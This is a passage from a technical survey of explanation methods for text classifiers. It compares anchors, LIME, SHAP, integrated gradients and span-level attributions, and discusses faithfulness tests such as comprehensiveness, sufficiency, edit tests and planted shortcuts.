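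When they used BERT to replace words for a 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews, agreement was still 0.83, but the method was ten times slower and the anchors were longer. All of these networks ignore word order, so the results are little evidence of how anchors behave on transformers.

### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

Because the program only estimates precision, Ribeiro and colleagues state their condition as

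$$P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

They set $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The outer probability allows for the chance that the program draws copies that make the set look better than it is. The condition therefore means that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the altered copies that keep the anchor also keep the label.

An anchor's estimated precision applies to altered copies of the original sentence, not to all texts that contain the same words. Ribeiro and colleagues claim more when they say that if "not" and "bad" are in a sentence, the network will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95. Their procedure replaces words in place, so in every altered copy of "This movie is not bad", "not" comes directly before "bad". The copies never include a sentence such as "The food was bad and I will not return", which also contains both words and which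 a good classifier should label negative. The sampling supports a narrower rule, that "not bad" in roughly this kind of sentence leads to a positive label.

For the same reason, two anchors with different labels can apply to the same new text. For example, {not, bad} might be an anchor for a positive review and {never, return} for a negative one, and both would apply to "Not bad, but I would never return". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts but consider them unlikely. They recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

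The length of an anchor is also informative. Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor with nine of twelve possible conditions for a person whom a classifier put in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change would have altered the prediction, so the anchor mainly showed that the case was close to the boundary. Alibi can return an empty anchor if the label almost never changes, whatever the program replaces. An empty anchor would suit the many "not spam" labels that result from a lack of evidence for spam.

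Anchors and GrASP patterns can both appear to a user as a few highlighted words, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Anchor | Sequential pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The rule lists words in no order, but the altered copies keep them in their original positions | The tokens must match in order, with a limit on gaps |
| Attributes | Usually the exact words | Text, lemma, part of speech, hypernym, entity type or sentiment |
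| Source of the label | The classifier's predictions on altered copies | Gold labels, or predicted labels if the user mines those |
| Distribution behind the precision figure | Altered copies of one text | Texts in a collection |
| Reuse on new texts | Easy to apply, but the precision may not carry over | Designed for reuse, with a precision that should hold for similar collections |

The difference in attributes is a matter of convention, because the definition of an anchor allows any readable condition. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used parts of speech to explain a program that tags words. One of their anchors for tagging "play" as a noun was that the previous word is a determiner.

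### Word sets with a formal guarantee

An anchor allows a few exceptions, but another line of work requires explanations that have none. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes how to do this by writing the classifier as a set of logical constraints and having a solver prove that part of the input is enough to imply the prediction. The paper covers classifiers in general, including neural networks.

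*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used such proofs to check anchors for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, on tabular data. One classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian.

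Their basic algorithm starts with all the input's features. It considers each one in turn and drops it if the solver proves that the remaining features still imply the label. This takes one solver call per feature. For the pit viper, the result has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The algorithm can't drop any of them, but a shorter explanation may exist, because the result can depend on the order in which it tries the features. Finding the shortest explanation is believed to be harder.

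On two of the five datasets Ignatiev and colleagues used, the anchors for more than 99% of instances had at least one counterexample, and on two others, the anchors for more than 80% did. These results are less bad than they sound, because an anchor with a precision of 0.95 may have exceptions by design. They also allowed any possible combination of features to serve as a counterexample, including ones that might never occur, though the toad was a real entry in the data.

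Text makes formal guarantees harder to use. If any word can replace any other, almost every word may turn out to be necessary. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, therefore limit the replacements. A network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and they allow the vectors of the left-out words to move only within a bounded region. A set of words $E$ from text $t$ is a robust explanation if

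$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t),$$

where $M$ is the network, $x$ is the embedded text and $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$ contains every version that keeps the words in $E$ and moves the others within their regions. Among these sets, they look for the cheapest, which in the simplest case is the one with the fewest words.

The region can be a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each word or a box that encloses its nearest neighbours. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so an explanation may include a word only because of a replacement that nobody could write. If the region is too large, the explanation becomes useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was already the whole review at a radius of 0.1.

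A robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 for any distribution of copies within the bound. In the example with five occurrences of "very", {good} would fail if the bound allowed all five to change into words that the classifier doesn't count, because a single such copy breaks the guarantee. The formal explanation would have to include a "very".

La Malfa and colleagues found that anchors for sentiment classifiers often weren't robust. Their method can make an anchor robust by adding as few words as possible. It can also look for an explanation that excludes certain words, such as a film director's name. If none exists, some change to the name within the bound alters the label, so the decision depends on the name when it shouldn't.

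La Malfa and colleagues' method scales poorly because the search must repeatedly prove a statement about every point in a region, which is much harder than running the classifier on a few thousand copies. They worked with fully connected and convolutional networks and texts of up to 100 words. The method also needs the network's weights, and its guarantee depends on the size and shape of the region, which users may find harder to judge than a list of sample sentences.

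### The cost of querying

Anchors take less computation than proofs but still need many queries. For a text with 20 distinct words and a beam width of 10, the first two rounds have up to 165 candidates. Testing each with 50 queries can take more than 8,000 runs of the classifier to explain one label.

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that finding an anchor took a few seconds to a few minutes. The search takes longer for larger classifiers. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per text for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, classifying short film reviews as positive or negative. Their method, first released in 2025, reuses work from earlier explanations.

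When MAnchors explains a text, it stores a rule from partway through the search, when precision is about 0.8. For each new text, it looks in memory for a text that is similar enough. If it finds one, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text. For example, a rule that contains "best" for one positive text might become a rule that contains "nice" for another. It then continues the usual search from this new rule, adding words until the precision reaches 0.95. If it finds no similar text, it runs the full search.

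| Classifier and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 8.7× |
| Gemma 2 (2B), sentiment (SST-2) | 270 s | 59 s | 4.6× |
| Gemma 2 (2B), news topics | 259 s | 89 s | 2.9× |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 s | 19 s | 1.7× |

The gain is largest for Llama, where queries take up most of the time and MAnchors needs 87% fewer of them. But at a minute per text, MAnchors is still more practical for auditing a sample of decisions than for showing a reason next to every message.

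Yu and colleagues report nearly identical precision for the two methods, but this result is harder to interpret because they set $\delta = 0.6$. By their own definition, that setting requires only 40% confidence that an anchor reaches the threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper. They used the same setting for both methods, so the comparison of speed is fair, but the anchors may have a weaker guarantee than users expect.

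For Llama, the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues explain that a stored rule may fit the new text poorly, so the search has to add words to compensate. MAnchors is designed to filter out adapted words that contribute little, but the longer anchors suggest that some remain. A word can then appear in the explanation for one review because of a similar word in another, and a text's anchor can depend on which texts the program explained before it.

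## Attribution scores compared with rules

An anchor either includes a word or leaves it out, while an attribution scores every token by its contribution to the prediction, so a display can shade some words darker than others. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are common ways to compute these scores.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's sausage sentence is a good test case for all three. Let $N$, $B$, $H$ and $S$ be 1 if "nothing", "better", "hot" and "sausages" are in the text and 0 if they aren't. The score for the positive label is then

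$$z = -0.1 - 0.4N + 1.2B - 0.9NB + 0.5HS,$$

which is 0.3 for the full sentence.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME two years before anchors. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For text, it makes about 1,000 copies of the input and deletes a random number of distinct words from each. It runs the classifier on the copies, weights each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. A word's score is its coefficient in this linear model.

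The coefficient is roughly the average effect of having the word in the text, so it depends on what else the copies contain. Suppose each word stays in a copy with probability $p$, all copies count equally, and the program fits $z$. "Better" then gets $1.2 - 0.9p$, because it adds less to $z$ when "nothing" is also present, and "hot" gets $0.5p$, because it has no effect without "sausages". If the copies keep half the words, "better" scores 0.75 and "hot" 0.25. If they keep more than about 86%, "hot" scores higher. LIME's ranking therefore depends partly on how many words the program removes.

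The unit of the score also varies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the original method fits a linear model to probabilities, although such a model can predict values below 0 or above 1. A score of 0.1 then means that the word adds about ten percentage points on average. If the model is fitted to the logit $z$ instead, the score is a change in log-odds, which is further from what the user sees. Madsen and colleagues describe another version, a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, so a word without a score may still have had a small effect.

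Because the copies are random, the scores can differ between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should consider this uncertainty when deciding whether to trust an explanation.

### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are tokens and the payoff is the classifier's score. If $F$ is the set of tokens and $f(S)$ is the score when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ gets

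$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in the score when it is added, if the tokens are added one at a time in random order. "Better" adds 0.3 if "nothing" is already there and 1.2 if it isn't. Each case occurs in half the orders, so the Shapley value of "better" is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 each for "hot" and "sausages" and -0.85 for "nothing".

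The four values add up to 0.4, the difference between the score of the full sentence (0.3) and the score with none of the words (-0.1). This property is called local accuracy, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies it as the property that distinguishes SHAP from the original LIME. With it, a display can show how much of the total each word accounts for.

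The exact sum has too many terms for most texts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear regression like LIME's also yields Shapley values if it weights the copies correctly. For $M$ tokens, a copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a model to a sample of copies of the text, each keeping only some of the tokens. For a text with four tokens, copies that keep one or three get twice the weight of copies that keep two. The full text and the empty one get infinite weight, so the fitted model has to match the classifier's output on both exactly.

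SHAP and LIME both depend on the classifier's output for texts with missing words, which may not be valid inputs. Madsen and colleagues add that someone could deliberately build a classifier that behaves fairly on these altered texts and unfairly on real ones, so that the explanations hide the unfairness. Anchors that use UNK replacement should be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

### Integrated gradients

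Integrated gradients need access to the network but don't delete any words. A gradient measures how the score responds to a slight change in the input. It can miss important words if it is taken only at the original text. For example, if a review contains so much praise that the network's score has levelled off, the gradient for each word of praise may be zero.

The method therefore starts from a baseline $b$, such as a sequence of padding tokens, and moves in $k$ small steps to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

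$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x}_m)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \tilde{x}_m = b + \frac{m}{k}(x - b).$$

A neural network represents each token as a vector of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of the results for the vector's components. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the network's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

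If $N$, $B$, $H$ and $S$ rise together from 0 to 1 in the sausage sentence, the gradient for "better" falls from 1.2 to 0.3 and averages 0.75, the same as its Shapley value. The averages for the other words also equal their Shapley values. The methods agree here because $z$ has a simple form, but they can disagree for a real network. The points between the baseline and the text don't correspond to any text, since no token lies halfway between padding and "sausages". According to Madsen and colleagues, how well integrated gradients reflect a language model depends on at least the task.

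### How much a word adds and which words are enough

The scores for the sausage sentence can now be set beside the effect of deleting each word from the full sentence:

| Word | Shapley value or integrated gradient | Contribution lost if deleted | In the best anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing" | -0.85 | -1.3 | no |
| "better" | 0.75 | 0.3 | no |
| "hot" | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| "sausages" | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |

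"Better" has three times the score of "hot", yet the anchor is {hot, sausages}. These results are consistent because the score measures how much a word adds, averaged over situations in which other words may be missing, while the anchor is a set of words that is enough to keep the label. "Better" adds a lot when "nothing" is absent, but it isn't enough for a positive label when "nothing" is present. "Hot sausages" adds less but is enough whatever happens to the other two words.

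A user who sees only highlighted words cannot tell whether they come from attribution scores or from a rule. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests how much these two kinds of explanation can differ.

### LIME and anchors on known classifiers

The default versions of LIME and anchors were run 100 times on short reviews, using classifiers simple enough that we know which words matter. For a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", both methods picked out "good".

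They then tested the classifier mentioned earlier, which accepts reviews containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad", on a review with all three words. LIME gave "good" the highest score, "not" and "bad" equal positive scores, and the other words scores near zero. The anchor was {good} in every run, the same as for the first classifier.

When the classifier instead required either both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good", LIME gave all four words the same score. The anchor was {not, bad} in some runs and {very, good} in others. Repeating "very" changed the anchors but not the LIME scores, because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word at once. Mardaoui and Garreau had already proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2021) that when a classifier requires several words, LIME gives them equal scores regardless of how often each occurs.

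These examples favour LIME, but it is easy to construct one that favours anchors. A classifier might label a review positive if it contains "good" and at least one of "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the Shapley values are 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 for each of the others. The values are the same for Lopardo and Garreau's classifier, although the two classifiers disagree about a review that contains only "good" and about one that contains only "not bad". Anchors distinguish the classifiers because {good} has a precision of only 0.75 for the new one, so its anchor must also include "not" or "bad".

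### The ℓ-index

Lopardo and Garreau also compared the methods on logistic regressions trained on real reviews. In a logistic regression, the contribution of a word is its weight times its TF-IDF value, so we can rank the words in a review by their true importance. Let $\Lambda_N(z)$ be the $N$ most important words in review $z$ and $E_N(z)$ the $N$ most important words according to the explanation. The ℓ-index is the average overlap over a collection $C$ of reviews,

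$$\ell_E = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z \in C} J\big(E_N(z), \Lambda_N(z)\big),$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard index used above for anchors. An anchor has no fixed length, so they set $N$ to the number of words in each review's anchor and took the same number of top words from LIME.

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB films |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ℓ-index | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors, ℓ-index | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
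| LIME, seconds per review | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors, seconds per review | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

One could object that the index measures whether a method finds the most important words, whereas an anchor only has to be sufficient for the label. Lopardo and Garreau point out that the most important words and a sufficient set need not coincide. An index based on sufficiency might well reverse the result. In the sausage sentence, the two highest Shapley values belong to "better" and either "hot" or "sausages". Holding such a pair fixed keeps the label in only 75% of altered copies, compared with 100% for the anchor.

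The objection seems right as a defence of the method, but the index is still useful as a warning about how people may read anchors. It measures how often users would be mistaken if they took the highlighted words to be the most important ones, which on IMDB is nearly always.

The choice of ranking doesn't explain the mismatch by itself either. Agreement was only slightly better in the later study by Lopardo and colleagues, which compared anchors with the words they should contain in theory. The low scores probably come mainly from confident predictions, where any of many sets of words is enough to secure the prediction.

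The test used LIME, a linear method, to explain a linear classifier. LIME's high scores are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a neural network, where words can interact in many ways.

### What each form leaves out

Token scores leave out interactions, as the two classifiers with identical Shapley values show, and they also leave out word order. LIME and SHAP create the altered copies by deleting words, without rearranging the rest, so they do not test whether "nothing" has to come before "better". Anchors have the same limitation. A GrASP pattern specifies the order, although the classifier being explained may not use it.

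Rules don't show how strongly a word affects the prediction. Lopardo and Garreau tried two logistic regressions. In the first, "good" had a weight of 5. In the second, it had a weight of 10 and the other words had small random weights. The anchor was {good} for both models.

Rules can also leave out the evidence against a label. In the first of these regressions, "love" had a weight of -1. LIME gave it a score, but the anchor did not include it. In the sausage sentence, the word with the largest effect is "nothing", which counts against the positive label and is not in the anchor. Someone reviewing a borderline moderation decision would want to see such words. Anchors explain only the predicted label, but token scores can also explain a label the classifier did not choose, which is useful when a user asks why a message wasn't classified as spam.

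We can't convert attribution scores into an anchor, or an anchor into scores. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores determine a ranking of the inputs, but not the reverse. An anchor contains even less information about strength, because its words aren't ranked. Scores don't determine the anchor either, because two classifiers can have the same scores and different anchors.

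### Scores for pairs and spans

Some methods give scores to pairs of tokens or to longer spans. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The most important single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but these do not show which tokens the model compared with each other. The most important pairs might be "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, and "USA" with "California". Pairs of spans, such as "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", are easier to understand.

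Joint contributions fall between token scores and rules, because they show which words belong together and still give them a strength. For the sausage sentence, the joint contribution of "nothing better" is $-0.4 + 1.2 - 0.9 = -0.1$ and that of "hot sausages" is 0.5. These two numbers explain the label better than the four token scores, and they match AXPLR's bottom-up strengths. But they depend on grouping the words correctly. Listing every word and interaction separately would produce the same misleading flat list as before.

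Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024; published at a conference in 2025) compared scores for single tokens, token pairs and span pairs in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. One of their token-pair scores, based on Shapley values, is the average of how much each token adds when the other is already present. To find spans, they build a graph with tokens as nodes and these scores as the strengths of the links, then use the Louvain algorithm to find groups of closely linked tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a group form spans, and the score of a span pair is an average of its token-pair scores.

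Two tokens can have a high pair score without interacting. In the sausage sentence, the formula gives 0.25 for "hot" with "sausages" and 0.23 for "better" with "hot". In this classifier, "hot" and "sausages" matter only together, while "better" and "hot" do not interact. The second pair scores highly mainly because "better" matters by itself.

### Comparing tokens, pairs and spans

Sun and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and BART, on natural language inference (SNLI) and fact-checking (FEVER). They computed each form of explanation with Shapley values, attention and gradient-based methods, for a total of 12 comparisons. Because a pair of spans contains more words than a single token, they matched the number of distinct tokens each form could use.

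No form of explanation was best on both tests. When Sun and colleagues removed the highlighted tokens to see whether the label changed, single tokens did best in 7 comparisons and token pairs in 5. When they kept only the highlighted tokens to see whether the label stayed the same, spans did best in 7 and single tokens in 3. They suggest that spans include context words that the model doesn't need but that make the remaining text more coherent. On FEVER, however, spans and pairs did little or no better than randomly chosen text on the second test.

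They also measured agreement with the parts of the text that human annotators had marked. Spans and pairs generally did better than single tokens, but some of the scores are less impressive next to the random baseline. These are the average precision scores, in percent, for the tokens highlighted for BERT on SNLI:

| | Shapley | Attention | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
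| Token pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Span pairs | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |

Random highlighting probably does well because the texts are short and the annotators marked much of them. The results for BART were better, with span pairs scoring 76.3 to 82.8 against 70.0 for random pairs. Matching the annotators' pairings was harder. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs based on attention scored 57.4, but those based on Shapley values scored only 30.2, against 33.8 for random pairs.

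In the last main test, a second model predicted the first model's labels from texts with the explanation marked. Spans helped most in 9 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F-score over no explanation. Sun and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for usefulness to people, citing earlier work in which such results correlated with human judgements. Madsen and colleagues say that simulated users lead to over-optimistic results. The markings may also reveal some information about the label, since they come from the model that assigned it.

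The study did not test anchors or other rules, and both of its tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Sun and colleagues leave simpler, single-text tasks for future work. The sausage example is therefore better evidence for using spans in spam filtering than these results are. When a classifier reacts to a combination of words, one score for the whole phrase is easier to interpret than separate scores for its parts.

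## Testing whether a pattern is the classifier's reason

Suppose a classifier flags every message containing the word "free" as spam and ignores everything else. The SiPix pattern (a positive word, a determiner and a proper noun) matches 100 messages in an inbox. In 95 of them, "free" occurs outside the matched tokens, as in "WIN a FREE Bluetooth Headset", where it falls in a gap between them. The other five don't contain the word.

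The pattern does not explain the label, even though its precision for predicted spam is 95%. If we reword the 95 flagged messages so that the pattern no longer matches, but keep "free", the classifier still flags all of them. If we delete "free" and keep the pattern intact, it flags none of them. A program that displayed "WIN a Bluetooth" as the reason for the label would therefore be wrong in every case.

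Neither high precision nor a surrogate's high fidelity can rule this out, because both are measured on messages as people wrote them, where the pattern and "free" nearly always occur together. To find out which one affects the classifier's decision, we have to change the messages.

### Removing the match or keeping only the match

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations, proposed two measures that are still in wide use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation highlights. Then

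$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens. Comprehensiveness is the probability lost when we remove the highlighted tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the probability lost when we remove everything else, so a low value is good, despite the name. (Some researchers reverse the scale.)

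If the classifier gives messages with "free" a spam probability of 1 and all others 0, each of the 95 flagged messages has these values:

| Highlighted tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern's match | 0 | 1 |
| "free" | 1 | 0 |

Real classifiers give less extreme values, which mean little unless they are compared with the values for random tokens. For explanations that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, removing LIME's top tokens lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random tokens. On a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens with the most attention lowered it by 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 for random tokens.

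In the "free" example, removing random tokens would even change the label more often than removing the pattern's match, which never changes it. If a message has 20 tokens and the pattern matches three, three random tokens from the other 17 include "free" about 18% of the time.

A wrong pattern can still do well on both measures if its match happens to include the word that matters. In "Free! Call The Mobile Update", the pattern matches the tokens "Free", "The" and "Mobile". Removing these tokens removes "free", and keeping only these tokens keeps "free", so the pattern gets perfect values on both measures even though the classifier does not use sentiment or parts of speech. The measures test the matched tokens, but not the attributes that the pattern requires of them.

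### Breaking the pattern and changing its words

To test the attributes, we need edits that treat the pattern as a rule. One kind of edit, $b$, changes as little as possible so that the pattern no longer matches. Another kind, $k$, keeps the match but changes the words, for example by turning "Free! Call The Mobile Update" into "Great! Call The Mobile Update". For $n$ matching messages $x_i$ that the classifier $f$ flags, let

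$$\text{break rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(b(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big],$$
$$\text{keep rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(k(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big].$$

If the pattern is the only reason for the label, both rates should be close to 1. The message with "Great!" loses its label, and this counts against the pattern. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, the share of labels that change, to grade edited texts that language models generate as explanations.

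Each requirement of a pattern needs a separate edit that breaks it. In "You are awarded a SiPix Digital Camera", replacing "awarded" with "shown" removes the positive word. Rewriting the message as "A SiPix Digital Camera, awarded to you" keeps the main words but changes their order. If the classifier still flags the reordered message, the order is probably not part of its reason, and a pattern that requires it is too strict. The program also has to run the pattern again after every edit, because the message may still match through another positive word.

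Edits that keep the match can reveal a vocabulary problem, where the attributes that describe a match are not the distinctions the classifier makes. Suppose another classifier flags any message that contains "SiPix", but the pattern only requires a proper noun in that position. Replacing "SiPix" with another proper noun would keep the match but could change the classifier's decision.

| Message | Does the pattern match? | Label |
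|---|---|---|
| "You are awarded a SiPix Digital Camera" | yes | spam |
| "You are awarded a Canon Digital Camera" | yes | not spam |
| "You are shown a SiPix Digital Camera" | no | spam |

On the original message, the pattern again has perfect comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Only the edited messages show that "a proper noun" is too general and that the positive word is irrelevant.

A real network may well respond to some proper nouns, such as electronics brands, but not others, such as cities, so testing one substitute is not enough. If we try 20 proper nouns that fill the same position in other messages, and the label stays the same for six, the keep rate is 30%. Those six words may suggest a narrower attribute that would describe the classifier better. An attribute can also be too narrow. If the classifier still flags "You are awarded a new digital camera", the pattern doesn't need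 a proper noun.

This test also finds errors in the attributes. In the earlier example, a program wrongly labeled "eating" in a restaurant review as a type of damage. Replacing "eating" with "rusting" would probably reveal the mistake, while deleting it would not.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a more general edit test, which Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this test, an explanation is unfaithful if an edit changes the prediction but the explanation doesn't reflect the edit. The opening example fails because deleting "free" changes the label, but the pattern still matches. One drawback is that the original test needs a separately trained editing network for each combination of model and dataset.

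### When either condition is enough

Now suppose the classifier flags a message if it contains "free" or matches the pattern. It flags all 100 messages, so the pattern's precision for predicted spam is 100%. Breaking the pattern changes the label of only the five messages without "free", and deleting "free" changes no label. Deletion therefore makes both look unimportant, although either is enough for a message to be flagged.

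No single test can handle all such cases. For a message that contains "free" and also matches the pattern, four simple classifiers give these results:

| What the classifier requires | Break the pattern, keep "free" | Delete "free", keep the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | spam | not spam |
| The pattern | not spam | spam |
| Either one | spam | spam |
| Both | not spam | not spam |

We need both columns to distinguish all four classifiers. We can make the table only because we know that "free" is the other candidate. If we didn't know that, we would have to remove everything except the pattern, as the sufficiency measure does.

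*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, notes that evidence can be sufficient without being necessary when the model could have reached the same label from other cues. It treats such evidence as a sign that the explanation doesn't reflect the cues behind the decision. That conclusion would be wrong for the classifier that accepts either condition, because the pattern is a real cue even though a second one makes it redundant.

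Tests that erase words assume that each part of the text contributes independently of the others, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to this assumption. It holds for a classifier that adds up word scores but not for one that accepts either of two conditions.

It also limits a more optimistic result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that tests of faithfulness often conflict, but prove that one set of scores would be optimal on ten common measures. The proof assumes that the sums of a single set of scores correlate best with the effects of removal, no matter which removals we compare.

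No set of scores gives a perfect correlation for the either-or classifier. Suppose we treat the pattern as a single unit and compare removing nothing, removing "free", and removing both. The effects are 0, 0 and 1, so a perfect correlation requires a score of zero for "free" and a positive score for the pattern. If we remove only the pattern instead of only "free", the effects are the same, but the pattern now needs a score of zero and "free" needs a positive score.

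Tests can also give conflicting results on trained models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that the explanations that do best on a test of how many tokens must be removed to change the label can have the worst sufficiency.

### Edited texts are unfamiliar to the classifier

A message reduced to "awarded a SiPix" is as unlike normal text as the UNK-filled copies used to find anchors, so the classifier's prediction for it can be just as misleading.

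Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing a word with a mask token to test its importance leaves only the mask token as input. That token never occurred in training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on random starting weights and other settings. If the classifier gives "great" a positive probability of 0.95, the word looks unimportant when the mask happens to get 0.90 and crucial when it happens to get 0.10.

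Earlier researchers had argued that when words in an input are replaced, we can't tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model, since we know that replacing the words caused the change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but an explanation based on such inputs partly reflects a random seed.

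They compared five ways of removing tokens from texts, using two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were. Accuracy fell least when tokens were replaced with the mask token or hidden from the model's attention. Replacing their vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking. Averaging over replacement words suggested by a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, but that result is harder to interpret because a suggested word can change the text's meaning.

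To solve this, they also trained the classifier on incomplete texts. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label but at least half of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also changed the test scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues used a random search over sets of tokens, keeping the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the sets it found had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for the standard classifiers and 31.6 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, sufficiency got worse by 16.9 points. Much of what looks like a good explanation under these tests may therefore come from fragments that push a standard classifier to an extreme probability.

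However, retraining isn't an option for someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because the retrained classifier might rely on different words.

In the same study, with a limit of about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation, anchors did worse than random search on both measures, on all five datasets in the main results. The comparison isn't quite fair. The anchor search looks for words that keep the label on altered copies of the text, while the random search chose its tokens by the same measure later used to grade them, so its good scores are weak evidence for its explanations.

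A milder remedy is to mask tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their importance scores, instead of removing all the top-scoring ones. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses such "soft" versions of both measures alongside the usual ones. For patterns, we can often avoid fragments altogether by replacing one ordinary phrase with another. For example, "You are awarded a Canon Digital Camera" is as normal a message as the original.

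### Planting a known reason

We usually don't know the right explanation for a real classifier's decision, so we can't check whether a test or method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by training classifiers to use a shortcut they had added to the training data themselves.

They used two datasets of film reviews and one of comments labelled for toxicity. They built three kinds of shortcut from made-up tokens. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

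To plant the ordered pair, they inserted both tokens, at most 50 tokens apart, into random texts from the dataset and labeled each text by the order of the two tokens. Adding these texts made the dataset 20% larger. To keep either token from being informative alone, they also put one of the two into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the shortcut determined the label, all of these classifiers were correct at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were correct on 50% of the same texts, no better than chance.

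With the answer known, they could measure how many of the highest-scoring tokens belonged to the shortcut. These are the results for short film reviews, with two of the shortcuts for BERT and one for an LSTM:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
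| Integrated gradients, mask or UNK baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

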